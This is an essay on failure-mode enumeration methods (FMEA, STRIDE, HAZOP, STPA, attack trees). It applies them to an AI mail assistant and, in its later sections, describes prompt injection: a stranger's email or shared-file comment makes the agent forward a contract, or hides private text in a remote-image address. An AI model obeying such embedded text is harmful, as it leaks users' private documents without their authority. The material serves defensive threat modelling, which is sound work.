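# Failure-mode enumeration as a security design method

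## What failure-mode enumeration is and where it came from

In failure-mode enumeration, engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out the effects of each failure, and change the design to prevent the failure or limit its harm. Safety engineers have used this method since the mid-twentieth century under the name failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Computer security has related methods, such as flaw hypothesis and threat modelling, and developers now apply them to AI agents, which read text written by strangers and can act for a user.

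All of these depend on the assumption that people who know a system well can list nearly everything that might go wrong with it before it does. That assumption is reasonable for a valve, but much less obviously so for software under attack.

### A valve that can fail in three ways

A failure mode is a specific way in which part of a system can fail to do what it should, or do what it should not. For example, a hydraulic valve that feeds oil to the cylinder under a cargo lift can leak, stick shut or stick open. The cause of a failure mode is whatever brings it about. Its effect is what it leads to, first at the valve and then for the whole lift, and the remedy is what the engineers do about it.

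| Failure mode | Share of failures | Possible cause | Effect at the valve | Effect on the lift | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 77% | Worn seal | Oil seeps past while the valve is shut | Platform sinks slowly under load | Mechanical lock at each floor |
| Sticks shut | 12% | Dirt in the moving part | No oil reaches the cylinder | Platform does not rise | Oil filter; hand pump for emergencies |
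| Sticks open | 11% | Broken return spring | Oil keeps flowing | Platform rises past its floor | Limit switch that stops the pump |

The lift example is invented, but the shares come from an appendix to the Reliability Analysis Center's handbook *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), which lists such figures for parts from accumulators to valves. The shares depend a good deal on the exact part. Relief valves, for example, open too early in 77% of recorded failures and leak in the rest.

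A failure mode is easy to confuse with its cause. The handbook gives the example of a transistor with a cracked silicon die. The crack causes an open circuit between two of the transistor's terminals, and the open circuit is the failure mode because it can be observed from outside the part. A die can crack for many reasons, but a transistor can fail in only a few ways that affect the rest of the circuit. This is a large part of why lists of hardware failure modes stay short enough to finish.

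The same appendix has an entry for software, which lists design changes (46%), design errors (41%), user error (7%) and documentation error (6%). These are all causes of failure rather than descriptions of what a program does when it fails, presumably because software had no equivalent of "stuck open" to list. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the military standard behind the handbook, avoids the problem by stating that it does not apply to software.

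That standard also distinguishes two kinds of remedy. A corrective action, such as the oil filter, changes the design, process or material to remove the cause. A compensating provision, such as the hand pump, lets an operator cancel or reduce the effect.

### From weapons to cars and hospitals

The US military first set the procedure down in 1949, in MIL-P-1629. That was nine years before NASA existed, although the Reliability Analysis Center credited NASA with the invention. NASA spread the method. Its contractors were using variants by the early 1960s, and the agency issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. Civil aviation had a published version a year later. Ford brought the method into car making in the 1970s, after the fuel tank problems with its Pinto, and hospitals adopted it later. Fault trees, which start from one bad outcome and work back to its causes, originated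 separately. According to Boeing, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived them in 1962 and Boeing then applied them to the Minuteman missile.

The 1980 standard sets out the analysis in a fixed order. The analysts define the system and draw block diagrams of it. They list the failure modes of every item and interface, trace the effects of each, and grade each by the worst outcome it could lead to. Then they note how someone would detect each failure, propose corrections, and document the failures that no design change could correct.

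The method was always meant to change the design. In the foreword, the Department of Defense conceded that probably the greatest criticism of the method was that it had done little to improve designs, and blamed analysts for starting too late and working apart from the designers.

The standard has analysts treat each failure they trace as the only one in the system, with some exceptions. For example, if the first failure can't be detected, they also consider a second. Assuming a single failure is sensible for parts that wear out independently, because simultaneous failures are rare and leaving them out keeps the work finite.

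### Lists of flaws in computer security

Security teams arrived at similar lists in the 1970s, when several organisations had them attack operating systems and record what they found. In *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) examined three systems from different makers and sorted the flaws into seven classes. One class covers routines that do not fully check the values a program passes to them. Another covers memory that the operating system unintentionally shares with users, and a third covers checks whose result a user can invalidate before it is used. According to the report's foreword, the same flaw tends to reappear in system after system. This is the best argument for keeping a list, because a flaw found in one system is a good guess about the next.

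Clark Weissman turned the guessing into a procedure at System Development Corporation, a US software firm, and called it the flaw hypothesis method. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes four stages:

- The team studies the system and writes down suspected flaws, drawing on ten sources that experience had shown to be productive. Flaws in similar systems come first; others include unclear design, interfaces that nobody was responsible for, and odd behaviour when a user ignores a documented limit.
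- It confirms or rejects each suspicion, mostly at a desk and sometimes by a live test.
- It asks why each confirmed flaw exists and whether the same weakness occurs elsewhere. In one IBM system a simple coding error turned out to sit in a library macro, so that copies of it were scattered through the code.
- It recommends repairs, or outside controls for the flaws that nobody can practically repair.

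The method resembles FMEA, but it lists different things. FMEA lists ways a part can stop doing its job, such as a valve sticking. Weissman defines a flaw as an undocumented capability that someone can exploit to violate the security policy, so an operating system can do everything in its specification and still be flawed because it also does something nobody wrote down. The team has no drawing of these extra capabilities to go through item by item, so it has to imagine them.

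It is hard to tell in advance how many flaws a system has. Weissman quotes a 1976 study of an IBM operating system in which the team found more than twenty flaws in under ten hours of work, then went on confirming about one per person per hour until they ran out of time. This result casts doubt on the claim that a list of flaws can be complete, and it adds to a long-running criticism of finding and patching flaws as a route to security.

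Penetration studies also came late, since they needed a finished system to attack. Threat modelling moved the list back to the design stage, where it was meant to be made in FMEA. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every Microsoft product team to look for threats while still designing, using six categories of threat, known by the initials STRIDE, as prompts. The memo appeared in an internal journal and stayed out of public view for over a decade, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*. The approach caught on within Microsoft, and *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) dates the firm's documented methods from 1999 and describes a later version that people without security expertise could use.

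### What changes when someone wants the failure

When a spring breaks and a valve sticks open, the timing has nothing to do with who is standing under the lift, but an attacker chooses which failure happens and when. Abbott and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shared computer that crashes and scatters confidential data across people's terminals. This may be an accident, but if someone crashes the computer to collect the data, it is a deliberate disclosure. The failure mode is the same in both cases, but how often it happens and how bad the timing is will differ.

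The worked example depends on timing. A program requests data from a disk or tape, then stops before the data arrives. One section of the operating system cleans up after the program but leaves its memory marked as occupied because the transfer is still outstanding. Another section later registers the end of the transfer but does not update the memory record, so the memory stays unavailable until someone restarts the machine. In ordinary use, this happens only if a program stops between requesting the data and receiving it, but a hostile user can write a program that does so every time. The trick worked on machines from several manufacturers.

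One FMEA habit that suffers from this is the use of frequencies. Knowing that 11% of failed hydraulic valves stick open is useful, but if an attacker can cause any of the three failures, the figure for the one the attacker prefers is close to 100%. Security also has no such table of frequencies. Landwehr (1994) classified published security flaws but declined to make strong claims about how common each kind was, because the flaws were not a representative sample.

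The other habit is considering only one failure at a time. Suppose the lift injures someone only if the valve sticks open while the limit switch is dead, and each of these happens independently on one day in a thousand. By chance, both will happen on the same day only one day in a million, but someone who can cause both failures can cause them together.

The military standard did account for an enemy, in a separate analysis of how much of an aircraft still works after a hostile weapon damages it. But an attacker on a computer system usually gets working parts to do something harmful without damaging anything, and the analysis needs two more terms to cover that.

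### The confused deputy

Untrusted input is data that someone without authority over the system can write or influence. A privileged action is an operation that the system is allowed to perform but the source of the untrusted input is not. Neither is a fault in itself, and a bank's website routinely takes untrusted input and moves money. A system becomes vulnerable when the input can determine which privileged action it performs. The standard account of how this happens is a two-page story from 1988.

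In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy recalls an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory because it collected usage statistics in one of them. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

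It is hard to say which part failed, because the operating system applied its rules correctly and the compiler wrote where the user had told it to. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

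Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write.

This case is troubling for anyone enumerating failure modes because the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the operators later gave the compiler its extra permission. A review of the compiler alone or the permission system alone would have found nothing. To see the problem, someone would have had to check the new permission against every place where the compiler writes a file.

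Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare which authority it was using, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy's answer was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a token instead of a file name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no token for it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of the confused deputy problem.

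### The mail assistant

An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as running a search, changing a file, or sending a message. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the text's author has no authority to give one. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security vendor Semgrep, predicts that agents will create many more confused deputies and recommends Hardy's capabilities as the solution.

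An agent is worse off than the compiler in at least one respect. The compiler's programmers knew which input held the user's choice of file name, but an agent receives the user's request and a stranger's text in the same stream of words, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions.

The running example from here on is a mail assistant, an agent that reads a user's mail and documents and can send mail for the user. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) breaks a system down into external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them, and the assistant is small enough to describe fully in those terms.

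| Element | Kind | What it does | How outsiders can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Outside party | Makes requests; owns the mail and documents | By ordinary mail |
| Outsiders | Outside party | Anyone else who can send the user mail or share a file | – |
| Agent | Process | Reads the request and any retrieved text; chooses tool calls | Through text from either store |
| Tool runner | Process | Ordinary code that carries out the calls under the user's account | Only through the agent's calls |
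| Mailbox | Data store | Holds messages | By sending a message |
| Document store | Data store | Holds files | By sharing a file or commenting on one |

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent calls the tool runner, which fetches the new messages from the mailbox and returns their text. That text becomes part of the agent's input, and the agent then either writes the summary or makes another call. Every message from outside is untrusted input, and the agent that reads it can also send mail as the user, which is a privileged action.

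One of the messages contains an instruction for whoever is processing the mail to forward the latest contract to a certain address. If the agent complies, the tool runner receives a well-formed call, finds that the user's account has permission to send mail, and sends the contract. The tool runner is in the same position as Tymshare's operating system. In an FMEA table, the part is the agent, and the failure mode is that it follows text from the mailbox as an instruction. The local effect is a tool call the user never asked for, and the system-wide effect is that a private document is leaked.

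The outsider here needs only the user's address and never runs the assistant, whereas the person at Tymshare who typed the name of the billing file was a customer running the compiler. The outsider also doesn't have to be present when the damage happens, because a comment in a shared file can sit in the document store for months until an unrelated request brings it into the agent's input.

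## Building the list of failure modes

The leaked contract fills one row of an FMEA table for the mail assistant, and that row was easy to write because prompt injection is well known. To find the other rows, the team needs a routine that works even for people who have never heard of the attack. The team decides what belongs to the system, draws it, writes down its assumptions, and asks the same questions about every part of the drawing.

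Three sets of questions are common: HAZOP from chemical plants, STRIDE from software security, and STPA from accident research. Each has headings broad enough to cover almost any failure, but someone still has to think of a failure before writing it under a heading.

### The boundary, the drawing and the assumptions

Fixing the boundary means choosing which parts to analyse and which to take as given. The mail assistant's boundary contains the agent, the tool runner and the two stores. The user and the outsiders are outside it, and the team ignores the mail provider's servers and the user's laptop. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to stick mainly to what they are building or directly connect to. It also advises booking at least two hours, because teams usually spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

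The material needed to discuss failure modes can be hard to find. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, and found that setting the scope and obtaining architecture documents were recurring problems.

Next comes the data flow diagram, which shows the assistant's six elements and the flows between them. Analysts often start with a single box for the whole system and then open it up. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, note that one further level of detail is often enough. At that level the mail assistant has nine flows:

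1. User to agent: requests
2. Agent to user: summaries and answers
3. Outsiders to mailbox: messages
4. Outsiders to document store: shared files and comments
5. Mailbox to tool runner: messages the agent has asked for
6. Document store to tool runner: files the agent has asked for
7. Tool runner to agent: the text of those messages and files
8. Agent to tool runner: tool calls
9. Tool runner to outsiders: mail sent as the user

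Analysts also mark trust boundaries, which are lines between areas that deserve different levels of trust. Data that crosses one may need checking. A single line around everything the team builds is a poor fit for the assistant. Five of the nine flows cross that line, but the four between the stores, the tool runner and the agent do not. A stranger's message therefore crosses it once, on its way into the mailbox, and then travels to the agent along flows that look internal. The team would do better to draw another line between the stores and the agent, or to treat everything in the stores as coming from outside.

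Finally, the team writes down its assumptions. Microsoft's examples include assuming that cloud services are trustworthy and that all logged-in users mean well. For the mail assistant, a team might assume that nobody can alter the traffic between the agent and the tool runner because both run on one machine. Assumptions like this have a large effect on the finished list.

### Guide words from chemical plants

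HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began at the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1963, three people there spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a phenol plant. They first looked for alternatives to the design, then for ways the plant could deviate from it.

In a HAZOP, the team divides the plant into sections and states what each one is meant to do. It then combines a property such as flow, pressure or temperature with each of seven guide words. For each combination that describes a meaningful deviation, the team works out the possible causes and consequences and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The table applies the guide words to the oil supply of the cargo lift and to a request for a summary of the morning's mail.

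| Guide word | Oil supply to the lift | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| No | No oil reaches the cylinder | No summary appears |
| More | Too much oil; platform rises too fast | Summary covers mail the user did not ask about |
| Less | Too little oil; platform rises slowly | Summary leaves out some messages |
| As well as | Dirt travels with the oil | Agent writes the summary and also forwards a contract |
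| Part of | Oil lacks an additive | Summary gives the requests but not who made them |
| Reverse | Oil runs back; platform sinks | Agent sends private text out when it should only bring mail in |
| Other than | Someone has filled the tank with the wrong fluid | Agent deletes the messages and writes nothing |

An FMEA starts from a part, whereas a HAZOP starts from a deviation, such as "no oil", and looks for its causes and effects. The causes of "no oil" include a valve that sticks shut, an empty tank, a failed pump, and a hand valve that someone closed for maintenance and forgot to reopen. In the last case every part works, so a list of broken parts would probably not include it.

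The contract leak appears under "as well as". That row describes only what the agent does and leaves the cause for later, so a team could write it without knowing that prompt injection exists. This helps when the attack is new.

The difficulty is choosing what to combine the guide words with. A pipe has a short, familiar list of properties, but a request in English doesn't, so the team has to decide whether to consider its length, recipients, tone or something else. In a related point about chemical plants, the process safety consultancy Primatech says the standard guide words can produce any conceivable deviation, but warns that people who pick deviations from a standard set by rote will probably miss important ones.

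The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has a second set of guide words for clock time and sequence, which suit software and written procedures better than "more" and "less" do. Winther, Johnsen and Gran applied HAZOP to security in *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs* (2001), and King's College London's *Adapting Hazard Analysis for Security Analysis* covers guide words customised for malicious or unintentional interference with a system's data and operations.

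### STRIDE on the mail assistant

STRIDE-per-element, a later version of Kohnfelder and Garg's STRIDE, assigns a fixed selection of the six categories to each type of element on the data flow diagram, giving the team a grid to work through. Scandariato and colleagues list the selection as follows.

| Category | What happens | Outside party | Data flow | Data store | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
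| Spoofing | Someone passes as another person or program | × | | | × |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | | × | × | × |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | × | | | × |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | | × | × | × |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable to its users | | × | × | × |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they have no right to | | | | × |
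| *Elements in the mail assistant* | | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| *Cells to fill* | | 4 | 27 | 6 | 12 |

A diagram with *e* outside parties, *f* flows, *s* stores and *p* processes has 2*e* + 3*f* + 3*s* + 6*p* cells. The mail assistant's diagram has 4 + 27 + 6 + 12 = 49 cells.

The count depends on convention. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2014) includes spoofing of data flows, which would add nine cells here, but notes that this differs from how people usually teach the method and that these threats overlap heavily with others. Shostack counts repudiation for data stores only if the store holds logs.

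Each cell comes with a checklist in the form of a tree. At the top of one tree is the goal of spoofing a client. Its branches include stealing existing credentials, attacking the backup login, faking a login screen and exploiting weak authentication, and most of these divide further. The analyst goes down the tree and keeps whatever could happen in the system at hand. Here are six of the 49 cells, one from each category:

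| Element | Category | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Spoofing | A stranger passes as the user's colleague | Mailbox accepts a false sender name | Summary presents the stranger's request as the colleague's |
| Document store | Tampering | A contractor changes a shared price list | Anyone with the link can edit it | Agent quotes the wrong price to a customer |
| Tool runner | Repudiation | Nobody can tell who ordered a message | Log records only the user's account | User cannot disprove having ordered it |
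| Tool runner to outsiders | Information disclosure | A private file goes to the wrong person | Agent confuses two similar names | A stranger has the file |
| Agent | Denial of service | Agent stops before finishing the summary | One enormous message fills its input | User misses urgent mail |
| Agent | Elevation of privilege | Agent follows text from the mailbox as an instruction | Request and retrieved text arrive in one stream | An outsider receives a contract |

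The misdirected file is an accident, but Scandariato and colleagues define information disclosure in terms of an attacker obtaining the information, so a strict analyst would leave this row out. I would keep it, because the same cell has to cover someone who registers a look-alike address hoping the agent will mistake it for the real one.

Prompt injection is hard to categorize. Tampering with the mailbox is a poor fit, because the mailbox is meant to accept messages from outsiders. Tampering with the flow from the tool runner to the agent doesn't fit either, because the text arrives exactly as its author wrote it. That leaves elevation of privilege at the agent, which is one cell in 49. An analyst who thinks that cell covers only bugs that let someone take over a server could write "run the agent with limited permissions" and mark it complete without considering prompt injection.

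### What a full grid leaves out

The grid is useful because people working from memory tend to return to the attacks they know. With the grid, the team considers every cell, including ones nobody finds interesting, such as repudiation at the tool runner or denial of service at the document store. A reviewer can check afterwards that the team did so.

However, the cells come from the drawing, and the drawing may be wrong. The nine flows above leave out at least three things:

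- Most mail systems keep a copy of every sent message, so there should be a flow from the tool runner to the mailbox. It adds three cells. It also means that text written by the agent can come back later as input.
- If another company hosts the language model, that company is an outside party with a flow in each direction, which adds eight cells.
- A summary might contain a picture whose web address includes private text. When the user's screen loads the picture, the text goes to whoever runs that address. The data leaves from the user's laptop, which the team put outside the boundary.

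Nothing in the procedure would reveal these gaps, because a team could fill in all 49 cells of the grid even if the drawing was incomplete.

A cell can also cover more threats than anyone lists in it. Each of Shostack's trees ends in a branch labelled "other", which Shostack says makes every tree "technically complete", but the trees concentrate on the likelier threats. Someone could tamper with a backup tape, for example, but the tree for tampering with a data store does not mention tapes, because disclosure is a far easier attack on them. Microsoft warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. The students whom Scandariato and colleagues observed overlooked many threats.

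The analyst can also miss failures that arise from a combination of cells, because this method, like FMEA, treats each one separately. Checking every combination is impractical, since 49 cells make 1,176 pairs, too many to discuss individually. The problem at Tymshare came from combining the compiler's output code with its new permission, each of which was harmless alone.

Generating more threats automatically doesn't solve the problem. An early Microsoft prototype generated threats directly from the diagram, but Scandariato and colleagues describe its output as a very long list that the user had to prune. Its replacement only matched elements to threat categories and left people to identify the threats themselves.

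### How assumptions shorten the list

Pruning relies on assumptions, which Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) studied in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*. They collected 96 threat models of the same system, a service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students made 91 of the models and experts made five. Everyone worked from the same data flow diagram for two and a half hours and wrote their assumptions on a separate sheet. The researchers sorted the resulting 640 assumptions by how each one affected the list of threats.

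| Role of the assumption | Students (602) | Experts (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat applies | 24% | 18% |
| Sets a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

People mostly used assumptions to take threats off the list. One of the study's examples is "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every threat that involves a stolen key. About 40% of the assumptions took some security feature for granted in this way. Only about 9% referred to the attacker, even implicitly, which is odd because the exercise was about attacks.

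The study's set-up may explain some of this. The participants were short of time, and they considered only four of the six categories, leaving out denial of service and elevation of privilege. Five experts are also too few to show that experts exclude more than students do. But Van Landuyt and Joosen point out that industry teams are short of time too, and a method that produces more threats than anyone can discuss needs a way to drop some of them.

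Dropping threats is reasonable if the assumptions are true. The researchers judged only 39 of the students' assumptions (6.5%) implausible, but 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of them. One student assumed that delivery reports were useless to attackers, but the reports show who has received or read a document.

True assumptions can also become false, which is a bigger worry. Suppose the team assumes that only employees can comment on shared files, and so crosses out tampering with the document store. A year later, the company starts sharing files with contractors. Someone now has to reopen every cell that relied on the assumption, but will probably struggle to find them. Only about 30% of the assumptions in the study included their effect on the list. The rest contained only a fact, such as "passwords are encrypted".

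Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording each assumption along with the threats it excludes. They also describe a template by Shostack with fields for what happens if the assumption is wrong and who is following it up. The developers of SecureDrop, a system that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, publish their assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them.

Better diagrams would remove the need for some assumptions. A data flow diagram has no standard way to show that a flow is encrypted or that two processes share a machine, so analysts add such facts in prose. The study favors richer models of the system and explicit models of its attackers. This seems right to me, although richer models take longer to draw and go out of date sooner.

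### Unsafe commands

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the outcomes that the team most wants to avoid. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. The team defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and finds scenarios that could lead to them.

The control structure is a diagram of who or what directs the system. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands down to the thing it controls and gets feedback in return. A control action is one of these commands. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the automatic brakes of an airliner to show the four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The mail assistant's power to send mail has the same four:

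- **The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.** The brakes stay off after landing. The agent fails to send an urgent reply that the user asked for.
- **The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.** The brakes come on during takeoff. The agent sends mail when the user has asked only for a summary.
- **The command comes too early, too late or out of order.** The brakes come on too long after touchdown. The agent sends a draft before the user has approved it.
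- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down. A rule that forwards the user's mail during a holiday stays on afterwards.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". That is believable, since a command is either missing or present, and a command that is present can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But every entry must also state a context, and contexts can't be divided as neatly. "The agent sends mail" is useless as an entry because the agent is supposed to send mail. The entry needs a context, as in "The agent sends mail when the user has asked only for a summary", which the team can then turn into a requirement that the agent must not send mail in that case.

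STPA is stricter than STRIDE about what a team may leave out. An airliner's crew can brake by hand if the automatic brakes do nothing, but the STPA handbook still lists the missing brake command because, in the worst case, manual braking fails too. This rule makes the list longer, but it would have stopped participants in the assumptions study from removing a threat just by supposing that someone had installed a defence.

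Once the team has identified the unsafe commands, it works backwards to find their causes. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be faulty, its model of the situation may be wrong, or another controller may have given it a bad command. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, also lists wrong or missing external information as a cause, which could include a message from a stranger.

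The handbook describes what goes wrong better, though, in a passage about drawing the diagram. It distinguishes commands from feedback partly by authority. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but the pilot has no authority over the controllers, so the declaration is feedback. For the mail assistant, the user's request is a command and the contents of the mailbox are feedback. In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes feedback for a command. According to the handbook, confusing the two on the diagram rarely affects the results, but an agent that confuses them while running can lose the user a contract.

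STPA-Sec, the security version, keeps the early steps and adds deliberate causes at the end. For each flaw in a controller's decision rules, for example, the analysts also consider whether and how an adversary could introduce it. Because this step comes last, a team can identify a failure such as "the agent sends mail that nobody asked for" without any theory about who would want that. This order is attractive because a system usually has only a few outcomes that its owners could not accept, but far more possible attackers and methods.

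*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for paying less attention to data confidentiality and proposes a version based on data flows. For example, STPA-Sec could miss a leak in which the tool runner copies private messages into a log that the whole IT department can read, because every command was correct. STRIDE covers this leak under information disclosure, provided that someone has included the log in the diagram.

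### FMEA with an attacker in the table

A company that already uses FMEA may prefer to keep its table and change the columns. Schmittner and colleagues proposed this in 2014 with FMVEA (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis), which covers accidents and attacks together. The table below shows roughly what changes, with the lift valve as the accident and the contract leak as the attack.

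| Column for an accident | Valve | Column for an attack | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Sticks open | Threat mode | Agent follows text from the mailbox as an instruction |
| Cause | Broken return spring | Vulnerability | Request and retrieved text arrive in one stream |
| – | – | Threat agent | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Local effect | Oil keeps flowing | Local effect | Agent makes a tool call the user never asked for |
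| System effect | Platform rises past its floor | System effect | A private contract leaks |
| Frequency | 11% of valve failures | Attacker's means and motive; how easy the part is to reach | One email is enough |

The cause splits into a vulnerability and someone who exploits it, because a vulnerability does no harm on its own. A judgement about people replaces the frequency column, and two analysts could easily disagree about that judgement.

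The effect columns stay the same. *SAFE and Secure*, which describes another hazard analysis that includes attackers, makes it a principle to separate an error's cause from its immediate effect on a component. If a temperature reading is ten degrees too low, the heater that relies on it will overheat the room whether the sensor is worn or someone has altered the reading. The team can trace the consequences once and list both causes beside them.

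The causes may still need different remedies. Asking the user to confirm the recipient usually prevents the agent from sending a file to the wrong one of two people with similar names. It is a weaker defence against an attacker who has registered an address that looks right at a glance.

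## Tracing consequences and deciding what to fix first

The contract leak is one row in the FMEA table, but it can happen only if an outsider can put text in front of the mail assistant, the assistant can open the contract, and there is some way to get the contract out. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, lists the neglect of such combinations among FMEA's weaknesses.

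A list of *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is already too many to check, and longer chains are far more numerous. The 49 cells of the STRIDE grid make 18,424 groups of three and 211,876 groups of four. At one minute each, the groups of four would take a team 441 eight-hour days, most of them spent on meaningless combinations, such as a false sender name with an outage of the document store. Engineers avoid this by starting from an outcome they can't accept and looking only for the combinations that produce it.

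### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree has the unacceptable outcome, or top event, at the top and its causes underneath, joined by gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it happen, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them. Suppose the top event for the cargo lift is "the platform rises past its floor and keeps going". This happens only if a valve sticks open AND the limit switch fails, and the switch fails if its contact wears out OR its wire breaks.

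A cut set is any set of events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events means the rest no longer produce the top event. The lift's two minimal cut sets are the valve with the contact and the valve with the wire. Adding a burnt-out light bulb to either gives another cut set, but not a minimal one, because the top event happens without the bulb.

If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it, and the probability at an OR gate with inputs *p* and *q* is *p* + *q* − *pq*. Subtracting *pq* avoids counting the overlap twice. The lift's two one-in-a-thousand failures therefore coincide on one day in a million. If the contact and the wire each fail on one day in two thousand, the switch is dead on about one day in a thousand.

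NASA was slow to adopt fault trees, although Boeing was using them in the 1960s. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating risks. Until the Challenger accident in 1986, it relied on FMEA and other methods that don't use probabilities, and it took up fault trees in earnest only afterward.

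### Attack trees

An attack tree has the same gates, but the top event is an attacker's goal and the events below it are the attacker's steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the name with the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly, so these options sit under an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which needs an AND gate because the thief has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

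The analyst then gives each step at the bottom a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest alternative and an AND gate adds up the costs of its steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack is then to hire people to make threats, for $60,000. Raising the cost of bribery by $60,000 has therefore added only $40,000 of protection, which would be hard to see from a row about bribery alone.

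Schneier left the notation informal, and it was unclear when two differently drawn trees meant the same thing. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) settled this by defining a tree's meaning as a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of bottom-level steps. A single step counts as one attack. An OR gate pools the attacks of its branches, and an AND gate joins one attack from each branch, in every possible combination.

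Rewriting the tree with two rules gives the same result. The first rule replaces a step that can be carried out in only one way with its parts. The second applies when a step can be carried out in several ways, and writes out the whole attack once for each. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that this process always stops and always produces the same flat list. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, flattens into six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window.

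The list omits the order of the steps. Some later versions of attack trees, which *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) reviews, add a gate for steps that must happen in sequence. Others, according to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), keep only the minimal attacks, the counterpart of minimal cut sets.

### How a private document gets out

For the mail assistant, take the top event "a private document reaches an outsider". A full tree would include accidents, such as the agent confusing two similar names, and thefts that have nothing to do with the agent. The part that concerns hostile text looks like this:

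- **A private document reaches an outsider** (AND)
  - Hostile text enters (OR)
    - by mail
    - by shared document
  - The agent follows it
  - The agent can read the private document
  - The document has an exit (OR)
    - by mail that the agent sends
    - by a remote image that loads when the user's screen displays the answer

There are two entrances, two exits, and two conditions that every attack needs, so the tree has 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4 minimal cut sets:

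1. Text enters by mail, the agent follows it and can read the document, and the document leaves by sent mail.
2. Text enters by mail, the agent follows it and can read the document, and the document leaves by remote image.
3. Text enters by shared document, the agent follows it and can read the private document, which leaves by sent mail.
4. Text enters by shared document, the agent follows it and can read the private document, which leaves by remote image.

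A team can now compare repairs by counting what each one leaves open.

| Change | Minimal cut sets left |
|---|---|
| Filter hostile text out of mail | 2 |
| Block remote images | 2 |
| Filter mail and block remote images | 1 |
| Filter both mail and shared documents | 0 |
| Block both exits | 0 |
| Remove the agent's access to private documents | 0 |

The count is accurate only if each change works perfectly. A filter that catches nine hostile messages in ten makes attacks by mail less likely to succeed, but all four minimal cut sets remain. Removing the agent's access to the contract can work perfectly, but only if it covers every copy. If the contract once arrived as an attachment, the agent can still read it in the mailbox. Removing access also makes the assistant less useful. Other goals an outsider might have, such as getting the agent to delete mail, need their own trees.

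The data flow diagram didn't show that data could leave through the remote image, so none of the 49 cells covered it. The hostile text only has to make the agent put the contract in the image's web address. Sending the contract this way doesn't require a tool call, so the tool runner can't block it.

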